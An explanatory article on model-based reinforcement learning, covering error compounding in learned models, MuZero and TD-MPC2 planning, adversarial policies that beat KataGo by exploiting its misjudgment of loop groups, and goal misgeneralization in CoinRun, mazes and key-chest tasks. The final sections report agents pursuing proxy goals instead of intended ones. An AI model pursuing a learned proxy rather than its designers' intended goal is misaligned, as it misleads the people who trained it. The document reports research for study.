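A chess program can search ahead because the rules give it a model of the game. A program that plays Atari games or controls a robot usually has no such model, so it must either do without one, as DQN does, or learn one from experience. A learned model lets the agent compare plans before it acts. It also adds a new source of error, because each predicted step starts from the result of the one before and carries its errors forward.

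### How prediction errors compound

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong prediction spoils all the later ones. The probability that the predicted state is still correct is about 90% after 10 steps, 60% after 50 and 37% after 100.

The simulation lemma limits how much such errors can distort a value. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version for rewards that the agent knows and that lie between 0 and R_max, so that no value can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). For any fixed policy,

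|predicted return − true return| ≤ d · V_max / (1 − γ).

Here d is the error in the predicted probabilities, added up over all possible next states and averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real world. A model that moves 1% of the probability from the right next state to a wrong one has d = 0.02, because one probability is 0.01 too low and another is 0.01 too high.

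An agent that earns 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, has a true return of 100. If the model wrongly gives each step a 1% chance of leading to a dead end without rewards, the predicted return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The bound on the error is 0.02 × 100/0.01 = 200, which is more than the largest possible error. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 10, d would have to be 0.001 or less.

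For a given V_max, the bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. Methods without a model do no better in theory and often do worse, yet learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors. Jiang's explanation is that most programs predict a single next state and train on its distance from the real one, such as the difference between two images, instead of minimising d. An image of a chessboard with one pawn on the wrong square is very close to the correct image, but the position may be lost instead of won. A small distance guarantees a small value error only if similar states have similar values, as they do in standard linear control problems.

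A model that predicts single steps accurately can therefore still be poor for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a task called TwoRoom. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst for planning over long distances, perhaps because its sharper predictions led the planner to choose extreme actions. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, so accuracy may not be the cause.

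### Shorter plans for less accurate models

An agent can limit compounding by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguished the discount factor that measures success, γ_eval, from a smaller one, γ, that the agent uses for planning. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities from n observed outcomes of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

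(γ_eval − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n ).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. The first part of the bound is the cost of neglecting the distant future, which disappears when γ = γ_eval. The second part is the cost of errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

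Long plans are risky because they increase |Π|, the number of policies that can be optimal. If γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, barring ties. If γ is close to 1 and there are ten states with two actions each, at least 256 policies can be optimal. The more policies the agent chooses among, the more likely it is to overfit by choosing one that looks best only because of chance patterns in the data.

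The bound is too loose to help an agent choose γ. In the ten-state example, with γ_eval = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 outcomes per action and state, the bound is smallest near γ = 0.97, where it still allows a loss of 85 out of a possible 100.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and estimated models from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. They computed the exact best policy in each model for a range of planning discount factors. On average, the best discount factor was well below 0.99 and rose as the data increased. A long horizon thus made the agent perform worse even though its planning was exact. Jiang and colleagues also showed that an agent can choose a good discount factor by testing plans made from one part of the data on a model estimated from the rest.

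### MuZero's three functions

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has no access to the rules of the game during its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions, all of them neural networks:

- **Representation.** This function turns past observations, such as the last frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
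- **Dynamics.** Given a hidden state and an action, this function predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction.** Given a hidden state, this function outputs a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search as AlphaZero does, but it gets each new position from the dynamics function.

For training, the program takes a segment of a recorded game, computes the hidden state for its first position and applies the dynamics function to the next K = 5 actions in the record. It adjusts all three functions together to reduce

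Σ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + a penalty on large parameters,

where the sum runs over the first position and the five imagined ones. The target for the reward is the reward in the record. The policy and value targets are the same as AlphaZero's, except that in Atari games the value target is an n-step return that ends with the value estimate from a later search.

The model only has to predict what matters for choosing actions, because this loss does not compare the hidden state with the next screen. It can therefore ignore a moving background that has no effect on rewards. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each policy in the set.

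A model can give the correct value for one policy and still be too inaccurate to find a better one. Suppose that turning left gives a reward of 1 in each of two rooms, while turning right gives 5 in one room and −5 in the other. A model that treats the rooms as identical gives the correct value for an agent that always turns left, but an agent planning with that model can't work out when to turn right. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model is value equivalent for every deterministic policy.

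MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program. In Go, searches of ten seconds per move worked as well with the learned model as with the real rules, although searches in training took only about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, search helped much less, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the Atari model may have been less accurate.

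### Evaluating plans unlike the training data

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model achieves value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For many states, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with those the actions actually produced.

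The predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect over short horizons but got worse with each further step. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, no longer than the segments used in training.

He and colleagues next evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. A model from early in training also made large errors when it evaluated the same agent's later, better policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching deeper in a model won't find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

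To isolate the model's contribution to planning, they replaced the value network in the search with random play inside the model. They then compared a search guided by MuZero's policy network with a "free" search that treated all actions as equally promising:

| | Free search in the learned model | Search guided by the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly works, but far worse than with the real rules | Better than the policy network alone |
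| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy network alone |

Even where guided search helped, it improved play much less than the same search with the real rules.

### What the hidden states look like

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. They compared the decoded pictures with the real ones after up to 20 imagined steps in 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

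In the board games, the pictures stayed mostly correct and became blurry only after many steps. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts soon blurred or disappeared, and the pictures clearly differed from the real game after more than five steps, the length of the training segments. In Breakout, the decoder missed the ball even before the first imagined step. A poor picture doesn't prove that the model is poor for planning, because MuZero's model doesn't have to represent everything on the screen. So Guei and colleagues also measured errors in the predicted policies and values, which generally grew with the number of steps too.

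The search can even continue past the end of the game, because it has no rule for detecting that the game is over. In a Gomoku example, Guei and colleagues found blurred, impossible boards in this part of the tree. The value estimates there stayed close to the result of the finished game, so these boards did little harm.

### Two counterexamples to the loss

More data would not necessarily make the model correct. Jiang gives two small problems in which a false model's loss is equal to or lower than the correct model's when both are scored on predicting rewards from recorded actions. This loss is often called the "MuZero loss", but his analysis covers only the reward predictions, and the full loss also includes values and policies.

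In the first problem, the agent reaches state A or state C with equal probability, whatever its first move. In A, moving left gives a reward of 1 and moving right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. An agent that looks at its state before the second move can always earn 1.

A false model might instead have the first move always lead to a state B, where both moves give 0.5. If the recorded moves are random, the real reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The false model always predicts 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. The true model samples A or C at random, independently of which one occurred in the record, so it predicts the wrong reward half the time and has an average squared error of 0.5. Training therefore selects the false model, even with unlimited data, although it gives the best policy a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

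The second problem is deterministic. The agent moves left or right H times, and only the last move counts, with a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. A false model agrees with this except that it predicts a reward of 100 for moving right all H times. Random data contain both actions equally often at every stage, but only one random run in 2ᴴ consists entirely of right moves. With H = 30, that is about one in a billion, so almost no realistic dataset would expose the error. A planner that searched this model thoroughly would choose to move right every time.

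MuZero would correct this error once it tried the plan, but an offline agent could not. Jiang notes that training the model to assign high probability to the next observation avoids the second problem, but MuZero was designed not to predict whole observations.

### Why planning still helps

He et al. argue that MuZero performs well despite these results because its policy network keeps the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is most accurate. Under the PUCT rule, an action with a policy probability of 0.01 gets one fiftieth of the exploration bonus of an equally visited action with a probability of 0.5, so the search rarely follows the unlikely action unless its estimated value is much higher. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's value errors were smaller on paths explored with the policy's guidance than on those explored without it.

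The value network also matters. To test the model, He and colleagues removed this network, but throughout training the complete MuZero agents played much better with search than with the policy network alone. Guei and colleagues add that the search averages many value estimates, which reduced the errors in Go and Gomoku or at least limited them, but very large searches could make play worse.

A search that stays near the current policy can't easily discover a very different and better strategy. MuZero can still improve in small steps. The search finds a slightly better action, the agent tries it, and the new data make the model more accurate for the next search.

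### TD-MPC2: a short plan and a terminal value

TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to simulated robots. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists its five learned parts: an encoder that turns sensor readings into a hidden state z, a dynamics model, a reward model, a critic Q and a policy network π. Unlike MuZero, TD-MPC2 also trains its dynamics model to match the encoder's output for the next real state, which ties the predicted states more closely to the observations.

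At every step, the program plans as follows:

1. Sample 512 sequences of three actions, some from the policy network and the rest at random around the current best guess.
2. Use the model to score each sequence by r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, π(z₃)), where the last term is the terminal value.
3. Move the best guess towards the sequences with the highest scores, and repeat for a total of six rounds.
4. Carry out only the first action, then plan again from the next real observation.

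Engineers call this scheme model predictive control. It takes 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 model predictions for a single action.

The terminal value carries most of the weight. If a robot earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the three predicted rewards contribute about 3 to the score and the terminal value about 97. A longer plan would depend less on the critic but more on the model. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. After t steps, up to tε of the probability may be in the wrong place, so the score of an H-step plan can be wrong by up to

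ε · [ R_max Σ tγᵗ + γᴴ H V_max ],

where t runs from 0 to H − 1. This term comes from a bound that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *TD-M(PC)²*. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it is 2.9 for three steps and 18 for 20 steps. Meanwhile, the weight on an error in the terminal value falls only from 0.97 to 0.82.

Fairly short plans also work better in experiments. In *HaM-World* (2026), another planner for simulated robots did best on all four tasks when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. When it planned 20 steps ahead, its return on three of the tasks was between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than with its usual six.

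Replanning at every step keeps the model's errors from building up, but it is often unnecessary. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot follow its old plan until it strays too far from the predicted path. The allowed deviation is smaller where small movements have large effects, such as near the hinge of a door. On 30 simulated tasks with TD-MPC2, this reduced the number of model predictions by 54.5% and hardly changed the average score.

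### The planner and the policy

TD-MPC2's critic learns from the same kind of target as DDPG's, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), so it estimates the return of the policy network, even though the planner chooses the robot's actions. If the policy network outputs a bad action that the planner does not select, the robot never takes it, and no data correct the critic's estimate of its value. The same extrapolation error occurs in offline learning, but here the agent is still collecting data.

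Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of six states, two of them terminal. The agent knows all the rewards, but its value estimates for the terminal states are wrong. When it starts on the left, one step of lookahead is enough for it to choose the better terminal state, worth 10. It never visits the worse one from there, so its estimate for that state stays too high. When the agent starts on the right, this overestimate leads it to the worse terminal state.

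Suppose the critic correctly values the better end at 10 but overvalues the worse end at 12. On the left, the step towards the better end gives a reward of 3, so the planner compares 13 with 12 and chooses correctly. On the right, neither step gives a reward, so it compares 10 with 12 and chooses wrongly. An agent that compared only the estimated values would go to the worse end from either side and correct the error on its first visit.

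Lin and colleagues then compared the critic's estimates in TD-MPC2 with the average return of the policy network over 100 runs:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, "slide" task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The errors were largest for the robots with the most complicated actions, where the policy network has more ways to differ from the planner. Lin and colleagues also argue from theory that the gap between planner and policy can grow during training. Their bounds allow the gap to grow but don't show that it does, and the researchers describe the main bound as quite loose.

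Their remedy adds a term to the policy network's training objective that rewards actions the planner was likely to choose in the same situation. It needs fewer than ten new lines of code and greatly reduced the overestimates in all four tasks. On 14 movement tasks for the humanoid with hands, the new method's average return was more than double TD-MPC2's. On seven tasks with the dog and a simpler humanoid, the average improved only slightly, mostly because of the dog.

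In another test on two tasks, a policy network that only imitated the planner, without using the critic, did almost as well. Avoiding unfamiliar actions therefore seems to matter more than the exact method used to avoid them.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the cause more directly. It modifies MR.Q, a method whose policy network normally collects the data, so that a planner collects the data instead. This change alone produced value overestimates in nearly every environment and worsened performance. TD-MPC2 overestimated less than the modified MR.Q, but its values were still much too high in several environments. These comparisons measured overestimation against the return of the behaviour that collected the data, while Lin and colleagues measured it against the return of the policy network.

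The difference matters because the critic can be wrong in two ways. *DPMPC* (2026) separates them:

estimate − planner's return = (estimate − policy's return) + (policy's return − planner's return).

The first bracket is the critic's error about the policy it is meant to evaluate. The second remains even if the critic is perfect, and it is negative whenever the planner does better than the policy network. Suppose the policy's return is 60, the planner's is 80 and the critic's estimate is 70. The estimate is then 10 too high for the policy and 10 too low for the planner. The second bracket is zero if the policy network behaves like the planner, so *DPMPC* replaces the usual simple policy network with one that can represent more complicated choices.

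The planner's recorded actions go out of date as the planner improves, so a method called BMPC plans again from old states and imitates the new actions. According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), the model may never have trained on these new actions, which brings back the problem that imitating recorded actions was meant to avoid. EfficientTDMPC therefore penalises actions with uncertain predicted returns when it computes the new plans.

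Other methods apply a similar penalty when the robot acts. Spieler and Behnke's planner lowers a plan's score if several critics' estimates for it differ. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) applies this penalty to the terminal value in its method, PL-MPC, which builds on TD-M(PC)². PL-MPC also trains the critic on three-step targets and trains the policy network to more strongly imitate actions from successful attempts.

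The table shows average returns on some of their humanoid tasks. The target is the return the benchmark's designers set as a reference for success. The TD-MPC2 results are after two million training steps and the others after three million, which somewhat favours the newer methods.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 | 852 | 658 | 700 |
| Slide | 210 | 902 | 910 | 700 |
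| Sit, hard version | 744 | 821 | 635 | 750 |
| Hurdles | 86 | 199 | 466 | 700 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 | 98 | 387 | 800 |

On the hard balancing task, bringing the policy network closer to the planner made no difference, probably because the planner rarely produced anything worth imitating. PL-MPC did better on that task and on the hurdles, but its results varied widely between training runs and stayed well below the targets. Across the 13 humanoid tasks, PL-MPC's average return was higher than TD-M(PC)²'s on eight and lower on five.

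The effect of each change also depended on the task. Without the three-step targets, PL-MPC's return fell from 387 to 186 on the hard balancing task but rose from 466 to 530 on the hurdles.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues also trained both methods only in simulation, then tested them on a real robot arm that had to place a wrench over a nut. PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 19, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

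## KataGo: a superhuman Go program certain of winning games it loses

A Go program does not need to learn a model, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. Its search can still fail if its values are wrong. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, and its known mistakes in solved endgames mostly lose it a fraction of a point. Yet an opponent that loses to most amateurs can beat it almost every time by leading it into positions whose values its network gets badly wrong.

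### How KataGo learns who is winning

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

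David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it plays against itself, and its value output learns to predict the winner of each game. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the value output learns more slowly than the policy output because a game has many moves to learn from but only one result. KataGo compensates by playing more games and using fewer moves from each. It also learns to predict who will own each point of the board.

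### An adversary trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed. They estimated that this version of KataGo had learned from about 57 million games, played like a weak professional when it didn't search, and was superhuman when it searched with more than 128 visits per move.

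The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. In its search, it chose its own moves in the usual way and drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy output. It trained only on its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, Wang and colleagues gave it a stronger opponent. They moved through later versions of KataGo, then increased the amount of search.

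The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing no longer affected the result, the adversary lost every game.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version. Training the new adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. It learned to capture large groups of stones that form a loop. The table shows its win rates with 600 visits per move.

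| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the drop from 97.3% to 72% is too large for that. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

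The adversary is otherwise a poor player, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A strong human player on the team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the same server. This player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat any opponent. The attack thus works across a class of positions and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

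### One lost game

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move:

- **Move 9.** The adversary's strange opening moves have already put KataGo ahead. KataGo estimates its winning chance at over 90%.
- **Move 20.** The adversary starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning that it cannot avoid capture.
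- **Move 74.** The adversary begins to use the "dead" stones in an encirclement. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones form a loop around the small group while white stones gradually close in from outside.
- **Move 189.** KataGo could save the loop with a simple move and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and the loop can no longer escape.

The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering. According to Wang and colleagues, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

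In such games, KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly before it settles. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme.

Before move 189, KataGo still had a winning move, so a high estimate was correct for optimal play. The harmful error was overestimating the position after the losing move. Suppose the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at 99.5% after the saving move and 99.6% after a move elsewhere. The program then plays elsewhere, even though that move loses with best play and the saving move wins. When every move seems to win, the program's choice depends on tiny differences between the estimates.

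An early and much weaker version of KataGo was harder to beat with some of these attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, some of which happened to save a group in danger.

They also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, it had built a loop or was one stone short of completing one. In four, it could have captured the loop but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that a player finishing a won game would also naturally make, so they don't prove that it had detected the danger.

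### Why search seldom finds the danger

As in the chess endgames, search corrects an error when the network judges later positions more accurately than the first one. Here its later judgments are no more accurate, because the same loop is present in every position until the capture. A search that ends before the capture therefore averages many evaluations that contain the same mistake.

The wrong values also make the capture harder to find. On the opponent's turns, the search favours replies that lower KataGo's estimated winning chance. If every reply appears to leave KataGo at 99%, nothing directs the search towards the capturing sequence. If the search follows each move of that sequence one time in ten, it needs about 1,000 visits to reach the end of a three-move sequence once, and about 100 million for an eight-move one.

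Even after the search finds the capture, the many earlier estimates delay the correction, as they did in Leela's pawn race.

To test how much search KataGo needs, Wang and colleagues took ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had originally missed the win in all ten, but it ranked a winning move first in five of the positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

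The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance from the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by an older adversary against KataGo with far less search. KataGo was also given a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with one million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times as much search as programs normally use in tournaments against each other.

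### Training on the attack

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way, many of them chosen by hand. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the new KataGo when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when it played with search.

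Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version. The adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured loops, though in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the test on KataGo versions that had trained on such positions for longer. One new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training, but another adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 version.

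Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no loop. KataGo gives away two stones when it needs to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves it forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper searches.

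### Nine rounds and a different network

A fixed set of positions may be too narrow, so Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in Wu's training, and the rest were self-play.

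With enough search, the final KataGo won most games against all the adversaries it had trained on. But a ninth adversary, trained against this final version, beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, from outside the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final KataGo had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version from before the nine rounds when both used 4,096 visits.

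The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Most layers of a convolutional network combine information only from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer layer lets every point use information from every other point, which might make a large loop easier to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

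The table shows the new adversaries' win rates at different amounts of search by the defending program. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Defending program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
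| KataGo, December 2023 | No loop | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | Loop | – | – | 78% | 467% |

All three defences made attacks harder, and more search lowered the win rate of every adversary for which the table gives two figures. None of the defences matched a human amateur, who can defend against the loop attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the loop first.

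The transformer result is the hardest to interpret because the transformer was trained for the equivalent of only 563 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for the May 2024 version of KataGo. A larger transformer with more training might do better, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule this out.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computation.

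### Rare positions or a missing concept?

Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the error might arise because the network has learned something like this procedure: start anywhere in a group, follow its stones in every direction, and add up the liberties and eyes until the group ends. A loop has no end, so the procedure would keep going round and count the same liberties again.

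Suppose a loop has six liberties and the stones surrounding it have eight. In a simple race to capture each other, the side with fewer liberties usually loses, so the loop is in danger. If the network counts the loop's liberties twice, it gets 12 and evaluates the loop as safe.

Experiments with small changes to the board support part of this account. Wang and colleagues took positions with a loop and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. A few groups of values in the network's 26th layer also changed sharply, and the same groups had changed in a version that trained on loop positions. The loop itself therefore seems to cause the error, although these experiments don't show that the network counts liberties twice.

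Wu estimates that the simple procedure works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it fails in principle, the group is often safe. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated rule. With the usual logarithmic penalty, giving a lost position a 99% chance of winning incurs a penalty of −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6. If the network makes this error on one training position in 100,000, the average penalty rises by less than 0.00005.

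Self-play could make the problem worse. KataGo trains against a copy of itself, so if one side overrates a loop, the other probably does too and may never attack it. The side with the endangered loop can then win, which confirms the wrong value. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the transformer, which has no convolutional network, had the same weakness.

Over the nine rounds, KataGo played many games in which recognising a loop was essential, so rarity alone does not easily explain the results. It learned to beat each adversary but then lost to loops of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues think this suggests that the network still lacked a general concept of a loop, which human amateurs learn easily. However, each adversary mostly built its own style of loop, so the many training games may not have been varied enough.

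The two explanations are compatible. Wu told Go Magic that people can also misjudge these groups at first, because an ordinary rule of thumb for recognising eyes fails on a loop. People usually understand the exception after a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of many combinations.

### Later networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Against a set of KataGo networks, the mixed network won 60.9% of games and the convolutional one won 53.6%.

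The mixed network also had a lower mean squared error when evaluating loops, 1.07 compared with 2.58. On the usual scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, a network that always output 0 would have an error of 1, so the mixed network was still unreliable. In 24 recorded games played by Wang and colleagues' adversary, the estimated probability of a successful attack fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, although newly trained adversaries had defeated the earlier defences.

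The convolutional network misjudged loops even though it had learned from human games, so the error can arise without self-play. Large loops are rare in human games too, which fits the view that the network misjudged them because it had seen too few examples.

In 2026 the KataGo project released transformer networks, which the analysis service AI Sensei adopted. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for loops.

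In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that the added examples let KataGo correctly judge the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups can differ in their liberties, their eye sizes and the number of neighbouring groups they are fighting, and each difference multiplies the number of cases. However many examples the training includes, the network may still misjudge some combination with a large enough loop.

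## CoinRun: a goal learned in training that fails in new levels

Finding the positions that KataGo misjudges required an opponent trained for the purpose, but in the video game CoinRun, researchers showed that an agent had learned the wrong goal just by moving one coin.

### The game and the moved coin

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters, saws and pits of lava. A program generates every level from scratch, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. According to OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, the goal is to collect the single coin at the end of the level. The coin gives the only reward.

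Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The 2022 version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

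An agent that is good at running through levels collects many coins by accident, so its success rate can overstate how well it pursues them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the agent's small advantage might come entirely from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

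*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same behaviour with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. The agent's average reward hardly changed when the coin was invisible.

Slightly varying the coin's position in training greatly reduces the problem. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, the agent ran to the end without the coin less often. One reader of their chart estimated that 2% cut these failures by about two-thirds, though the agent died or got stuck more often. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

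### Mazes, keys and chests

Koch and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere.

In a second maze, the reward was a yellow gem in a random place, so the agent could not reliably reach it by learning to go to a fixed position. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow star or a red gem, and it nearly always went to the star, following colour rather than shape. Both choices are consistent with the training data, but going to the star would be a failure if the designer wanted the agent to collect gems.

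In the third environment, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests gives a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

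A learned goal can also fail when episodes run longer than they did in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent for episodes of 25 steps in a world with apples, monsters and shields. Apples gave a reward, monsters a penalty, and shields only protected the agent. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

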